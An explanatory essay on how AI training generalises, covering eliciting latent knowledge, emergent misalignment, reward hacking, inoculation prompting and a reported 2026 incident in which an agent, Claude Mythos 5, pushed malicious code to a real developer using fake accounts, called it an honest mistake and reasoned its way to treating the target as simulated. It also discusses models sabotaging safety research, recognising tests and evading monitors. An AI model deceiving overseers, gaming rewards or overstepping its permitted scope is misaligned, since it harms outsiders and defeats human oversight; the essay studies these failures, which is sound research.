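In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe what could go wrong when nobody knows the answers. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. But a forecast can look good either because the diamond is safe or because someone has swapped it for a fake. The predictor must represent the swap in some form, since it has to forecast what the camera will show afterwards.

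The researchers would like to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. They could attach a *reporter*, an extra piece of network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in English. They would train it on simple situations where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly about complicated ones. Two different reporters would do perfectly in that training. The *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. The *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from the video and the actions.

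| Situation | In training? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief carries it off on camera | yes | no | no |
| A thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | yes | no | no |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | no | no | yes |

Better labels for easy cases would not help. An easy case is one where people reach the true conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answer and have the same loss, however many easy cases are labelled. If people make a few mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does, just as copying the auditor fitted the expense labels better than following the policy did.

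Both reporters can also count as having generalised correctly. The simulator keeps doing exactly what produced its training labels, so it meets the specification standard if the scoring rule is agreement with human judgement. The translator meets the reality standard, and it meets the intention standard because the developers wanted to know about the diamond rather than their own opinions.

Burns and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this. They added a sentence to each question stating what the weak supervisor thought, so a student could match the supervisor's labels by repeating that sentence. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the extra reward for confidence, it was about 0.05, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. The students were as capable as before, but when predicting the supervisor became the easiest way to fit the labels, they mostly did that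 and stopped using what they knew.

### What might separate the two

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would produce the translator even in the worst case. They propose a method, try to describe a situation where it would fail, then propose another. One proposal is to have a trusted person secretly tamper with the vault and label the result. The tampering would fool an ordinary observer, so a reporter that simulates that observer would get these cases wrong. But training could then favour a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks for every trick that people can think of. Such a reporter would fail only on tricks beyond human understanding. That is a real improvement, but those tricks are the cases that worry the researchers most.

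Another proposal relies on inductive bias. A penalty on complexity might favour the translator, because it needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours, whereas the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. Suppose that a model of human reasoning takes 10 million bits and the dictionary takes 100 bits for each variable in the predictor. The dictionary then takes 1 million bits for a predictor with 10,000 variables, which makes the translator simpler, but 100 million bits for one with a million variables, which makes the simulator simpler. The penalty could therefore work for present systems and stop working as predictors grow.

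Developers could also compare a reporter's answers in different situations. For example, two burglaries might differ only in that the thief leaves a glove in view in one of them. A simulator would report a theft only in the case with the glove, and people might notice the inconsistency. Christiano and colleagues answer that a reporter could learn to give consistent answers as well as convincing ones, but doing this across many situations might take so much computation that answering honestly would be easier.

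The counterexamples in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" show that a method could fail, not that it probably would. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers it plausible that even the simplest method would produce the translator, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening and the reporter may most naturally read that off. Optimists can fairly say that a method can be useful without surviving every imaginable case. But anyone relying on such a method for a very powerful system needs some evidence about which reporter they have, and good scores on easy questions do not provide it.

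Looking inside the network may provide some evidence of which answer is correct. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, could usually recover the right answer from the middle layers even when the model's output was wrong. Burns and colleagues found that students trained on weak labels also represented the truth more clearly than their answers suggested. A probe trained on true labels scored 78% on these students, compared with 72% on models without that training and 82% on models fully trained on true labels.

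These results are encouraging for the translator, because they show that a network can represent the truth separately from what it outputs. But Burns and colleagues needed true labels to train that probe. If developers have true labels only for easy cases, a probe might instead pick out the network's representation of what people would believe, which matches the truth in all of those cases.

One method that Wen and colleagues report relies much less on the labels. It searches for an internal feature that ranks the two replies the same way in either order. Consistency doesn't determine which end of the feature means "better", so the method uses the majority of the weak labels to decide. Together with some further training, it reached a PGR of 0.93. It would be less useful for telling the two reporters apart, because a good simulation of human opinion also ranks the replies the same way in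 either order.

Better evidence would come from cases where people are confidently wrong but the truth can still be established, such as the secret tampering. Developers could keep these cases out of training and use them only to test the reporter. A reporter that answers them correctly is probably not simulating an ordinary observer, although it may still be simulating a well-informed one.

Even a perfect translator would answer only some hard questions. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to plain facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room. A predictor has to represent these facts because they affect what it will observe. Suppose a new drug would give patients two more months of life, with a good deal of pain. A translator could report both effects before anyone ran a trial. But whether the extra months are worth the pain affects observations only through what people say and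 do. The predictor may therefore represent only human opinions on this question, in which case a translator would have no separate answer to report.

For questions like this, developers may want something closer to a human simulator, if it simulates people who know all the facts and have thought carefully. Developers would still have to decide whose opinions to simulate and how much those people could change their minds. Burns and colleagues assume that nobody needs to solve such problems before aligning an AI well enough to do safety research. They may be right, since that AI would mainly need to avoid outcomes that almost everyone would call catastrophic. But this assumption means that their answer keys were not meant to cover the hardest questions about values.

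## How do good and bad behaviour carry over in today's language models?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, which has flaws an attacker could exploit. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In a control experiment, the users in the training conversations asked for insecure code to use in teaching, and the resulting model mostly did not give malicious answers. Both models had learned to write insecure code, so the flaws alone can't explain the difference.

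In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training on several kinds of artificial data, after reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and in models that had never had safety training. Training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore its good behaviour.

### What sort of author writes this?

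The leading explanation is that the model inferred what kind of character would write its training data. As *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes it, a language model first learns to imitate the many characters in human text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Someone who hands over flawed code without a warning resembles a malicious or sarcastic character more than a competent assistant. Training on such code therefore shifts the model towards those characters, who also behave badly on other subjects, such as medicine and money.

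This could happen quickly. Suppose the model begins with 99.9% of its weight on a helpful character and 0.1% on a malicious one. The helpful character puts an unmentioned flaw in 5% of its programs and the malicious one in 80%, so each flawed program multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 16. After three flawed programs, the malicious character has about 80% of the weight, and after four it has more than 98%. But if the user asked for flawed code to show to students, both characters would supply it equally often, so the odds would not change, as the teaching control suggests.

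Real training adjusts parameters gradually and does not do this calculation. The example also leaves out a third character, the incompetent programmer, who writes insecure code by accident and would have no reason to give malicious advice. Whether training favours the malicious character over the incompetent one depends on how common each is in the model's earlier training data and how well each fits the examples of insecure code.

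There is good evidence that something like a character is involved. Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after training, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features. They found several features linked to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" feature that controlled emergent misalignment more strongly than any other. They could also use this feature to predict which models would show emergent misalignment.

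*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced persona features to their likely origins. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features also brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training a model on those documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but training it on artificial pairs of instructions and replies made from the same content did.

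Training a model on text about villains had much less effect than training it to reply like a villain. This makes sense if the effect depends mainly on which character the model adopts when it answers. A model can learn a great deal about villains from a novel without treating the novel as an example of how to reply to users.

A developer who trained on flawed code by accident would call emergent misalignment a failure by the intention standard. The same model does well by the held-out standard, because it writes insecure code in response to new coding requests. It could also succeed by the pattern standard, because malicious medical advice is the correct continuation if a malicious author best explains the training data. Doomimir's remark that correct generalisation can imply something people don't want fits this case better than it fits CoinRun, because the teaching control shows that the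 model's behaviour depends on what the examples suggest about their author. But to call the result correct by the pattern standard, we would still have to show that malice explains the examples better than incompetence does.

### Cheating, and permission to cheat

Developers sometimes reward cheating by mistake when they train models. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, summarises a November 2025 study of the effects by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. The Anthropic researchers gave models factual knowledge about reward hacks, then trained them by reinforcement learning on tasks where those hacks would work. The models reliably learned to exploit the reward. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, including by trying to sabotage safety research.

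The cheating meets the specification standard because it earned full reward. The reward had never favoured the sabotage, which looks like another case of the model drawing a conclusion about character, with cheating as the evidence. Both began together, which supports this reading, although a shared cause might also explain the timing.

If cheating spreads because it implies a bad character, developers might stop the spread by changing what it implies. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour during training, then remove the instruction afterwards. Cheating during training then implies only that the model follows instructions. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that a similar change reduced the wider misbehaviour in the Anthropic experiment.

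*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025), which introduced one version of the method, sketches a mathematical model of it. The variable k stands for how fully a change learned with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. In a simplified example, a language model flatters users in 20% of its replies, and the rewarded replies in training flatter them 80% of the time. Ordinary training has to raise the rate by 60 percentage points. But if the model already flatters users 75% of the time when a prompt tells it to, training with that prompt needs to add only 5 points, so flattery without the prompt rises by about 5k points. Even if the change carries over fully (k = 1), the rate without the prompt ends at 25% instead of 80%.

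Developers want the good traits a model learns while training with an instruction to carry over in full when the instruction is removed. If accuracy rises from 50% to 90% during training but only half of that gain carries over, the model improves by just 20 points without the instruction. Wichers and colleagues therefore keep their instructions as simple as possible, to help the good traits generalise.

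The unwanted trait doesn't disappear, however. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes a model trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". With ordinary prompts, it very rarely gave malicious answers. Telling the model it was evil easily brought those answers back, and telling it only that it wrote insecure code, or that it wrote secure code, also did so to some degree.

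Inoculation therefore changes when a model misbehaves, but the model can still act as either character, as with Alice and Bob. The inoculated model passes the intention standard if the developer wants good behaviour only under ordinary prompts. It fails if the developer also wants good behaviour after telling the model to write secure code, which is itself an ordinary request.

### Two OpenAI studies of good behaviour

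Bad behaviour can spread from a narrow source, so good behaviour might too. Two OpenAI studies from 2026 tested whether it does, and their results seem at first to conflict.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* began with a worry that AIs might learn to misbehave from the many stories about misbehaving AIs. OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. The first trained on 230,000 invented documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs face a temptation and choose well. The second trained on the same number of documents in which the AIs choose badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

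The researchers gave the models three kinds of tests, each less similar to the documents than the last. The first kind used multiple-choice questions about fictional situations like those in the documents. The model that had read about good AIs chose best and the one that had read about bad AIs chose worst, although the differences were smaller than in the earlier study by Tice and colleagues that supplied the documents. The second kind consisted of seven conversational tests on topics such as deception and blackmail. Documents about good AIs and documents about bad AIs led to similar scores on five of them. Those about good AIs led to better behaviour in the blackmail test, but those about bad AIs led to better behaviour on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. In the third kind, the models acted as agents that could break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks. On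 average, the three models did not differ significantly.

This result is disappointing for anyone who hoped to teach good behaviour through stories, but fairly reassuring about the original worry, since the stories of bad AIs did no lasting harm. In the conversation tests, the model scored at least as well with either set of documents as with none. The researchers suggest that exposure to any text about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model.

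Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good behaviour directly. They used a language model to write realistic conversations in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering, each designed to test one of fifteen traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In one conversation, a user writing about Crohn's disease asks whether a trial the assistant cited earlier is real. The scoring rules reward the assistant for plainly retracting the claim and penalise it for inventing another source. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and standard tasks made up the rest. A baseline model had the same amount of training, all of it on standard tasks.

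On new conversations of the same kind, the trained model scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.41 for the baseline. It also did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently of the researchers' dataset, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

A more demanding version limited the good-behaviour training to conversations about health. The model still did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 tests in other subjects. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a large gain from health conversations alone, though the model still cheated often. In another version, the training left out health and science entirely, and the model still improved on health tests.

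| | Midtraining study | Study of beneficial behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What the model learned from | Documents about the choices of other AIs | Rewards for its own replies |
| When | Before training in reasoning | During reinforcement learning, to the end |
| Main comparison | Good documents, bad documents or none | Same amount of ordinary training |
| Tests close to the training | Clear differences in the expected order | Average score up from 0.41 to 0.61 |
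| Distant tests | No consistent difference between good and bad documents | Better on 44 of 53 |

The difference in results can't be due mainly to the tests, because the two studies share several of them. Both measured compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models, cheating on impossible coding tasks, and answers to questions used in research on emergent misalignment. The midtraining study changed what a model had read about AIs, while the other changed which of the model's own replies earned a reward. Vetter and colleagues found a similar contrast: stories about villains had less effect than replies written from those stories.

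The studies are consistent with each other. They suggest that practice in the assistant's role carries over further than stories about other AIs, at least for documents of this kind. Documents can still matter, since in the cheese-preference experiment they influenced how a model interpreted later examples. OpenAI's researchers also say that using different documents, more of them, or using them earlier in training might work better.

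The order of training is the main factor this comparison doesn't control for. In the midtraining study, long reinforcement learning came after the documents and could have masked their effects. The beneficial training continued until the end, so no later training could weaken its effects. A fair comparison would first reward the model for good conversations, then give it the same long training in mathematics and coding, and measure how much of the improvement remained.

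### How good is the evidence that goodness spreads?

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several other explanations for their result. To test whether the conversations alone had caused the gains, they trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model trained with the original rewards improved significantly on seven. This is the paper's most convincing control because it shows that the choice of reward mattered.

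Refusals explain at most part of the improvement. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and refusing is often an easy way to avoid harm. But on questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. In everyday conversations, its refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the model learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real conversations with users, which should look less like tests. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain across all 16 was only 3.6 points. The average gain across all 53 tests was 9.1 points, so the average for the other 37 must have been about 11.5, roughly three times as large. The two groups differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the model was recognising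 tests, but the 3.6-point gain is probably a better guide to the effect on ordinary users.

The researchers also asked whether good behaviour forms a single general trait. If there were one strong trait, a model that did well on one alignment test would usually do well on the others. They compared many OpenAI models on a large set of these tests and found an average correlation between tests of only 0.107, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. This correlation is weak, though higher than chance would produce. Developers can therefore infer rather little from a model's honesty in one setting about how it will behave in an unrelated one.

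By the intention standard, the beneficial training generalised well on most of these tests, since OpenAI wanted the traits to spread. Other tests in the study are closer to the persistence standard. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical guidance, the baseline's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. The trained model remained just as responsive to a prompt that encouraged careful guidance.

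Further training on bad medical advice made both the trained model and a comparison model worse at medicine. On a general test of misalignment, the trained model's score fell by 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had had no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning might provide much of the same protection.

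### A model that attacked and called the attack harmful

Most of these tests last for one conversation or a few steps. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, found a serious failure while testing AI agents on much longer tasks. These were cybersecurity challenges in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access and that the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of its 43 runs, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

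In the worst case, after failing to solve the challenge by permitted means, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by a developer unconnected to the test and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), when an outsider warned that the code was malicious, the model called it an honest mistake and then tried to add malicious code again. Nobody approved the change, and UK AISI found no actual harm.

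During the attack, the model described the developer as a simulated character. If it had really been misled, this would be a failure by the reality standard, and better information should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in a simulation that could not affect anyone. Agents on long tasks work from summaries of their earlier work. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was real and unconnected with the test, and then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

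After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 additions, so the facts that implied harm had no visible effect on what it did. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, showed some gap between their answers and their actions. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap in three models, all from Anthropic.

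A direct question also prompts the model to think about harm, while the task may not. In runs where models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. So some of the gap between models' answers and their actions could come from inattention rather than a settled wish to cause harm.

Mythos 5 often did consider whether its target was real and reached the convenient answer that it wasn't, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked. For example, Mythos 5 took the developer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the account was a planted target, although many real developers use such tools. Every invalid argument they observed favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more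 of these arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability doesn't explain this well. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

They suspect that training favoured models that reasoned their way to whatever conclusions let them finish, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training to confirm this. If they are right, the attack continued a habit that the reward had encouraged, rather than showing a model adopting a villain's character. That would also weaken the claim that reality corrects an AI's beliefs. Reality corrects a false belief only if the belief interferes with something that training rewards, and a belief that excuses a shortcut may instead help the model earn reward.

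UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting the limits it has been given. By this version of the intention standard, the attack was plainly a failure. The verdict is less clear for some challenges in the same evaluation, whose instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited network in 7 of 10 such runs. Although it was following the route the designers had intended, it was breaking the limit they had written, and a model that respects limits should have stopped or asked.

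### Why did the newer models attack less?

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 similar simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
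|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Anthropic's later models behaved much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later models mentioned this much more often. Both explanations could be partly true, and the rates in the table aren't enough to tell them apart.

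The two models that never attempted a delivery may have had very different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so a more skilled model with the same disposition might have gone ahead. OpenAI's next two models in the table attacked more often as their capabilities grew. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task. That is more encouraging if it would reason the same way when it didn't suspect a test.

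Even without such suspicions, a clean record only sets an upper limit on the rate of bad behaviour. Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs. If those runs were independent samples of one kind of situation, the true rate there would probably be below 1%, because a 1% rate would leave only about a 5% chance of seeing none. The real limit is higher, since the 300 runs came from 100 scenarios repeated three times. If the model suspected a test in 90% of the runs and behaved well for that reason, only the other 30 would be evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Seeing no attempts in 30 runs is compatible with a rate of nearly 10%.

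More runs of the same kind would not fix this if the model's suspicions grow with its ability. UK AISI also acknowledges that sophisticated models might act only when they are confident of success, and that its current methods of testing for sabotage might miss this. Tests on current models also cannot establish what happens when models become far more capable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

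The written reasoning that researchers rely on may also become less useful. Järviniemi and colleagues recount another incident, reported by Anthropic, in which the company's monitoring system would probably have missed the misbehaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. It is also unsafe to dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model believed nothing was real. Mythos 5 believed this about a real person, and OpenAI found signs of the same belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic from models working on real tasks.

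Jagadeesh and colleagues used real conversations as tests, which makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. This works well for measuring flattery or false claims, because ordinary conversations give a model many chances to produce them. But ordinary conversations rarely give a model a chance to escape oversight, so to test for that kind of behaviour researchers still have to invent situations, which the model may recognise as tests.

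## Which disagreements disappear once "correct" has one meaning?

Optimists and pessimists often describe the same experiment in opposite ways. If they would predict the same results for every further experiment, they disagree only about words. The table adds a standard of correctness to each main claim, which makes such cases easier to spot.

| The claim | With its standard written in | What is left to argue about |
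|---|---|---|
| The CoinRun agent misgeneralised | It failed the intention standard, because its designers wanted the coin | Nothing |
| It generalised correctly, and that is the danger | It met the pattern standard, because "go right" is the best-supported rule | Whether an independent measure favours "go right" |
| Evolution failed to align humans | Most people fail the specification standard, if fitness means a person's genetic share | Whether humans are evidence about AI |
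| Evolution succeeded | People meet the persistence standard, because they keep their inborn drives | Whether humans are evidence about AI |
| Capabilities generalise further | Trained skills meet the reality standard in new settings more reliably than trained motives meet the intention standard | Whether training installs the intended motive |
| Alignment generalises further | A system can judge outcomes, by the reality standard, long before it can bring them about | Whether its judgement survives a search for its errors |
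| Alignment will not survive the sharp left turn | An AI with the intended goal will later fail the persistence standard | Whether new ideas change an AI's goals |
| Training on easy problems works for hard ones | Models meet the reality standard on hard questions with known answers | Whether they do so where people are confidently wrong |

Nobody disputes what the CoinRun agent did, so the choice between "misgeneralised" and "malgeneralised" is only about vocabulary. Davis's characters in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* settle it in one exchange and then go on disagreeing about nearly everything else. In a comment on Soares's *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Steven Byrnes suggested that Soares was treating generalisation as something a mind does when it extends a concept. Byrnes uses the word only to mean that an AI learns in some situations and acts in others. Both uses are clear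 once people state them, and choosing between them doesn't change any prediction about an AI.

The two claims about whether capabilities or alignment generalises "further" can both be true of a single system. The pessimists' claim is about which motive training installs, while Beren Millidge's is about how widely an AI can apply a preference it already has. Suppose training leaves w at 1 in the AI companion that scores each option by K + wD, where K is help to the user and D is the user's dependence. The pessimists are right that training installed an unwanted motive. Millidge is also right, because the companion already prefers turning users against their friends (a score of 11) to giving frank advice (8), even if it doesn't yet know how to turn them. An AI's ability to judge options it can't yet carry out is therefore reassuring only if its preferences are good.

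### Did the two sides ever misunderstand each other?

One could object that this sorting is unnecessary because the parties always knew what they meant and disagree only about the facts. Much in the texts supports this objection. Byrnes states both claims about "further" side by side without difficulty. The forum debater who defended Millidge's view accepted an opponent's definition of the word, and they still disagreed. *Counting arguments in AI safety* says that many disputes about alignment come from simplifying the same reality in different ways, though people argue as if they disagreed about the reality itself. A reader called it "shocking" to say that the disagreement is merely semantic, and asked for examples. The author conceded that the wording was poor and that people do disagree about reality, but added that they sometimes fail to notice how much their models shape the argument.

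In one forum debate, an optimist took comfort in humans having "generalized correctly" to human values. An opponent asked what standard "correctly" referred to. We work out what human values are by watching what most people do, so most people are bound to act on them. The optimist admitted that the statement was a tautology and then offered a testable claim, that people very rarely fake kindness for 25 years and then turn on those around them. The opponent answered that hardly anyone has the chance to gain enormous power that way, and that some people who do have the chance take it. They reached this real disagreement about human behaviour only after the opponent asked what "correctly" meant.

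Readers of Soares's post also disagreed about whether his two imaginary AIs, one with a wrong concept of happiness and one with a mixture of goals, had different faults. The objection is therefore mostly right about the leading writers, who usually explain what they mean if you read enough of their work. It is less convincing about the wider debate, where people repeat the slogans without the explanations.

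### Byrnes's reconciliation

Byrnes wrote *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* in January 2025 to find out what each side was taking for granted. He starts from how people make open-ended progress, which is by generating new ideas, selecting the ones that hold up, and building on those. Each round changes their situation by giving them options and concepts that did not exist before. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons this way with roughly the same brains.

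In his account, the optimists assume that an AI has a robust motive to be obedient or helpful, and that people supervise it closely. Such an AI can apply its motive to a very wide range of situations and ask someone when it is unsure. The pessimists question whether the motive would stay robust in an AI that runs the whole cycle by itself and so keeps changing its own concepts and options. Both arguments can be sound, because they concern AIs with different amounts of independence.

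One answer Byrnes considers an optimist might give is that people could remain part of the cycle, so that whenever the AI and its users discover something, the users can say what they now want. He accepts that people used AI this way when he was writing, but he expects developers to build AIs that no longer need human help. He therefore sees a chicken-and-egg problem in plans to have AIs do most alignment research, because an AI that could do it without people would already be the kind of AI the research is supposed to make safe.

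An optimist could also accept that the AI will run the cycle alone, and expect its good motives to last because it will use its new ideas only on the problem people gave it. Byrnes thinks this could work, but not by default. He also doubts that solving assigned problems would be enough for a good future. For example, governments fund research on dangerous viruses that he considers far too risky, and they do so by choice, not for lack of technical skill. An AI that talked them out of it would be relying on its own judgement against the preferences of the people in charge. Millidge's argument would then be little reassurance, because it depends on the AI's knowledge of what people want.

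Or developers could do better than Ev, the demigod in Byrnes's story who gave humans their drives and left. They could use tools that examine a network's internal activity to make the AI explicitly want the right thing. Byrnes says only that such plans are "not completely certain to cause human extinction". They would have to keep working without later corrections, however many new ideas arise, and there is no historical example of anyone trying this.

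Byrnes also suggests what he calls a cop-out, in which developers could give AIs human-like social and moral drives, then count as good whatever those AIs come to want after learning and reflection. He compares this to how people are mostly content to leave the future to the next generation, even though they don't know what it will want. The intention standard would then apply only to the starting drives, not to the outcomes. In his later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, but says nobody yet knows what code would give an AI such drives.

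Some of what Byrnes wrote about the limits of AI is out of date. He noted that no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture, though he joked that this might already have changed. By late 2026, AIs had solved several famous open problems in mathematics.

Byrnes also claimed that public models could accumulate what they learned only within the text they were working on or when developers retrained them. Agents now keep notes and summaries through days of work, which partly answers this claim. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues set to write research papers were still poor at selecting which findings to keep, and held on to some they should have abandoned. So Byrnes's distinction still seems useful in fields where no computer can check the answers, though in mathematics AIs have already gone well past the point he described.

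### Does training pin down the intended motive?

Simplicia, the hopeful character in Davis's dialogues, cites an experiment in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers trained a small network on some of the addition problems for a clock with a prime number of hours, and it learned to solve the rest correctly. They found that the network places the numbers around a circle and uses trigonometry to count forward from one of them.

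A network with a slightly different design learned another method, which uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On the 12-hour clock, 2 and 4 add up to 6, and so do 1 and 5, or 8 and 10. The midpoint of each pair lies on the line that joins 3 and 9, so the network can read the sum from the line. This fails when the numbers are directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet. The network therefore learns a second circle with the numbers in a different arrangement. The two networks learned different mechanisms for the same rule.

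Simple counting would not have predicted this. Suppose the clock has 7 hours, which gives 49 addition problems, and training covers 30 of them. Each of the other 19 could have any of seven answers, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

7¹⁹ ≈ 11,000,000,000,000,000,

and only one of them is addition. Larger clocks make the odds far worse, yet trained networks find the rule. The usual explanation is that they have an inductive bias towards simple functions.

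Pessimists often argue by counting possible goals. They say that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals and that only a few are compatible with human survival, so without a special reason to expect a friendly goal, we should expect an unfriendly one. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attack a version of this argument about *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it plans to gain power. In that version, schemers can have many different goals and well-behaved AIs only a few, so training is more likely to produce a schemer. Simplicia's objection applies here too, since the same reasoning would imply that networks almost never work on new data.

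*Counting arguments in AI safety* explains the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. Someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, then draws a line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if they pick the line's two endpoints at random on the edge, 1/2 if they pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if they pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the line is drawn. Likewise, the proportion of goals that are friendly depends on how one lists the goals and on how training selects among them.

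A commenter replied that friendly goals are a tiny share of possible goals under almost any way of listing them, unless the list builds in specific information about what people value. The post's author answered that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Both accepted that counting is some evidence and that the details of training matter much more. That seems right, so the pessimists still need an argument about training.

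Doomimir grants that the shortest program that adds correctly up to some huge number would probably also add correctly beyond it. But he says this is a fact about those particular training problems, test problems and search method, and he doesn't expect it to hold for goodness. One reason is that raters make consistent mistakes, and a model that copies those mistakes fits their ratings better than a good model does. Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy, but she points out that networks also do well on messy subjects. For example, two programs that learned to represent English words from different texts produced representations that looked nothing alike, but these matched closely when researchers described each word by its similarity to a shared set of other words.

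Optimists and pessimists would expect different results if developers trained several models separately and tested them on cases where the raters' approval conflicts with the developers' wishes. Optimists would expect the models to mostly agree with one another and do what the developers wanted. Pessimists would expect them either to behave differently from one another or to agree on pleasing the raters. Agreement alone would not settle the disagreement, because separately trained models could all learn the same wrong rule.

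### Does a good motive survive new ideas?

Even an AI that starts with the intended motive might come to satisfy it in ways its designers would reject. In Byrnes's example, people who enjoy beautiful views used to climb hills to see them, and now some play a video game such as Zelda for the same enjoyment. An AI that wants to be helpful might likewise discover something that satisfies that desire better than helping people does.

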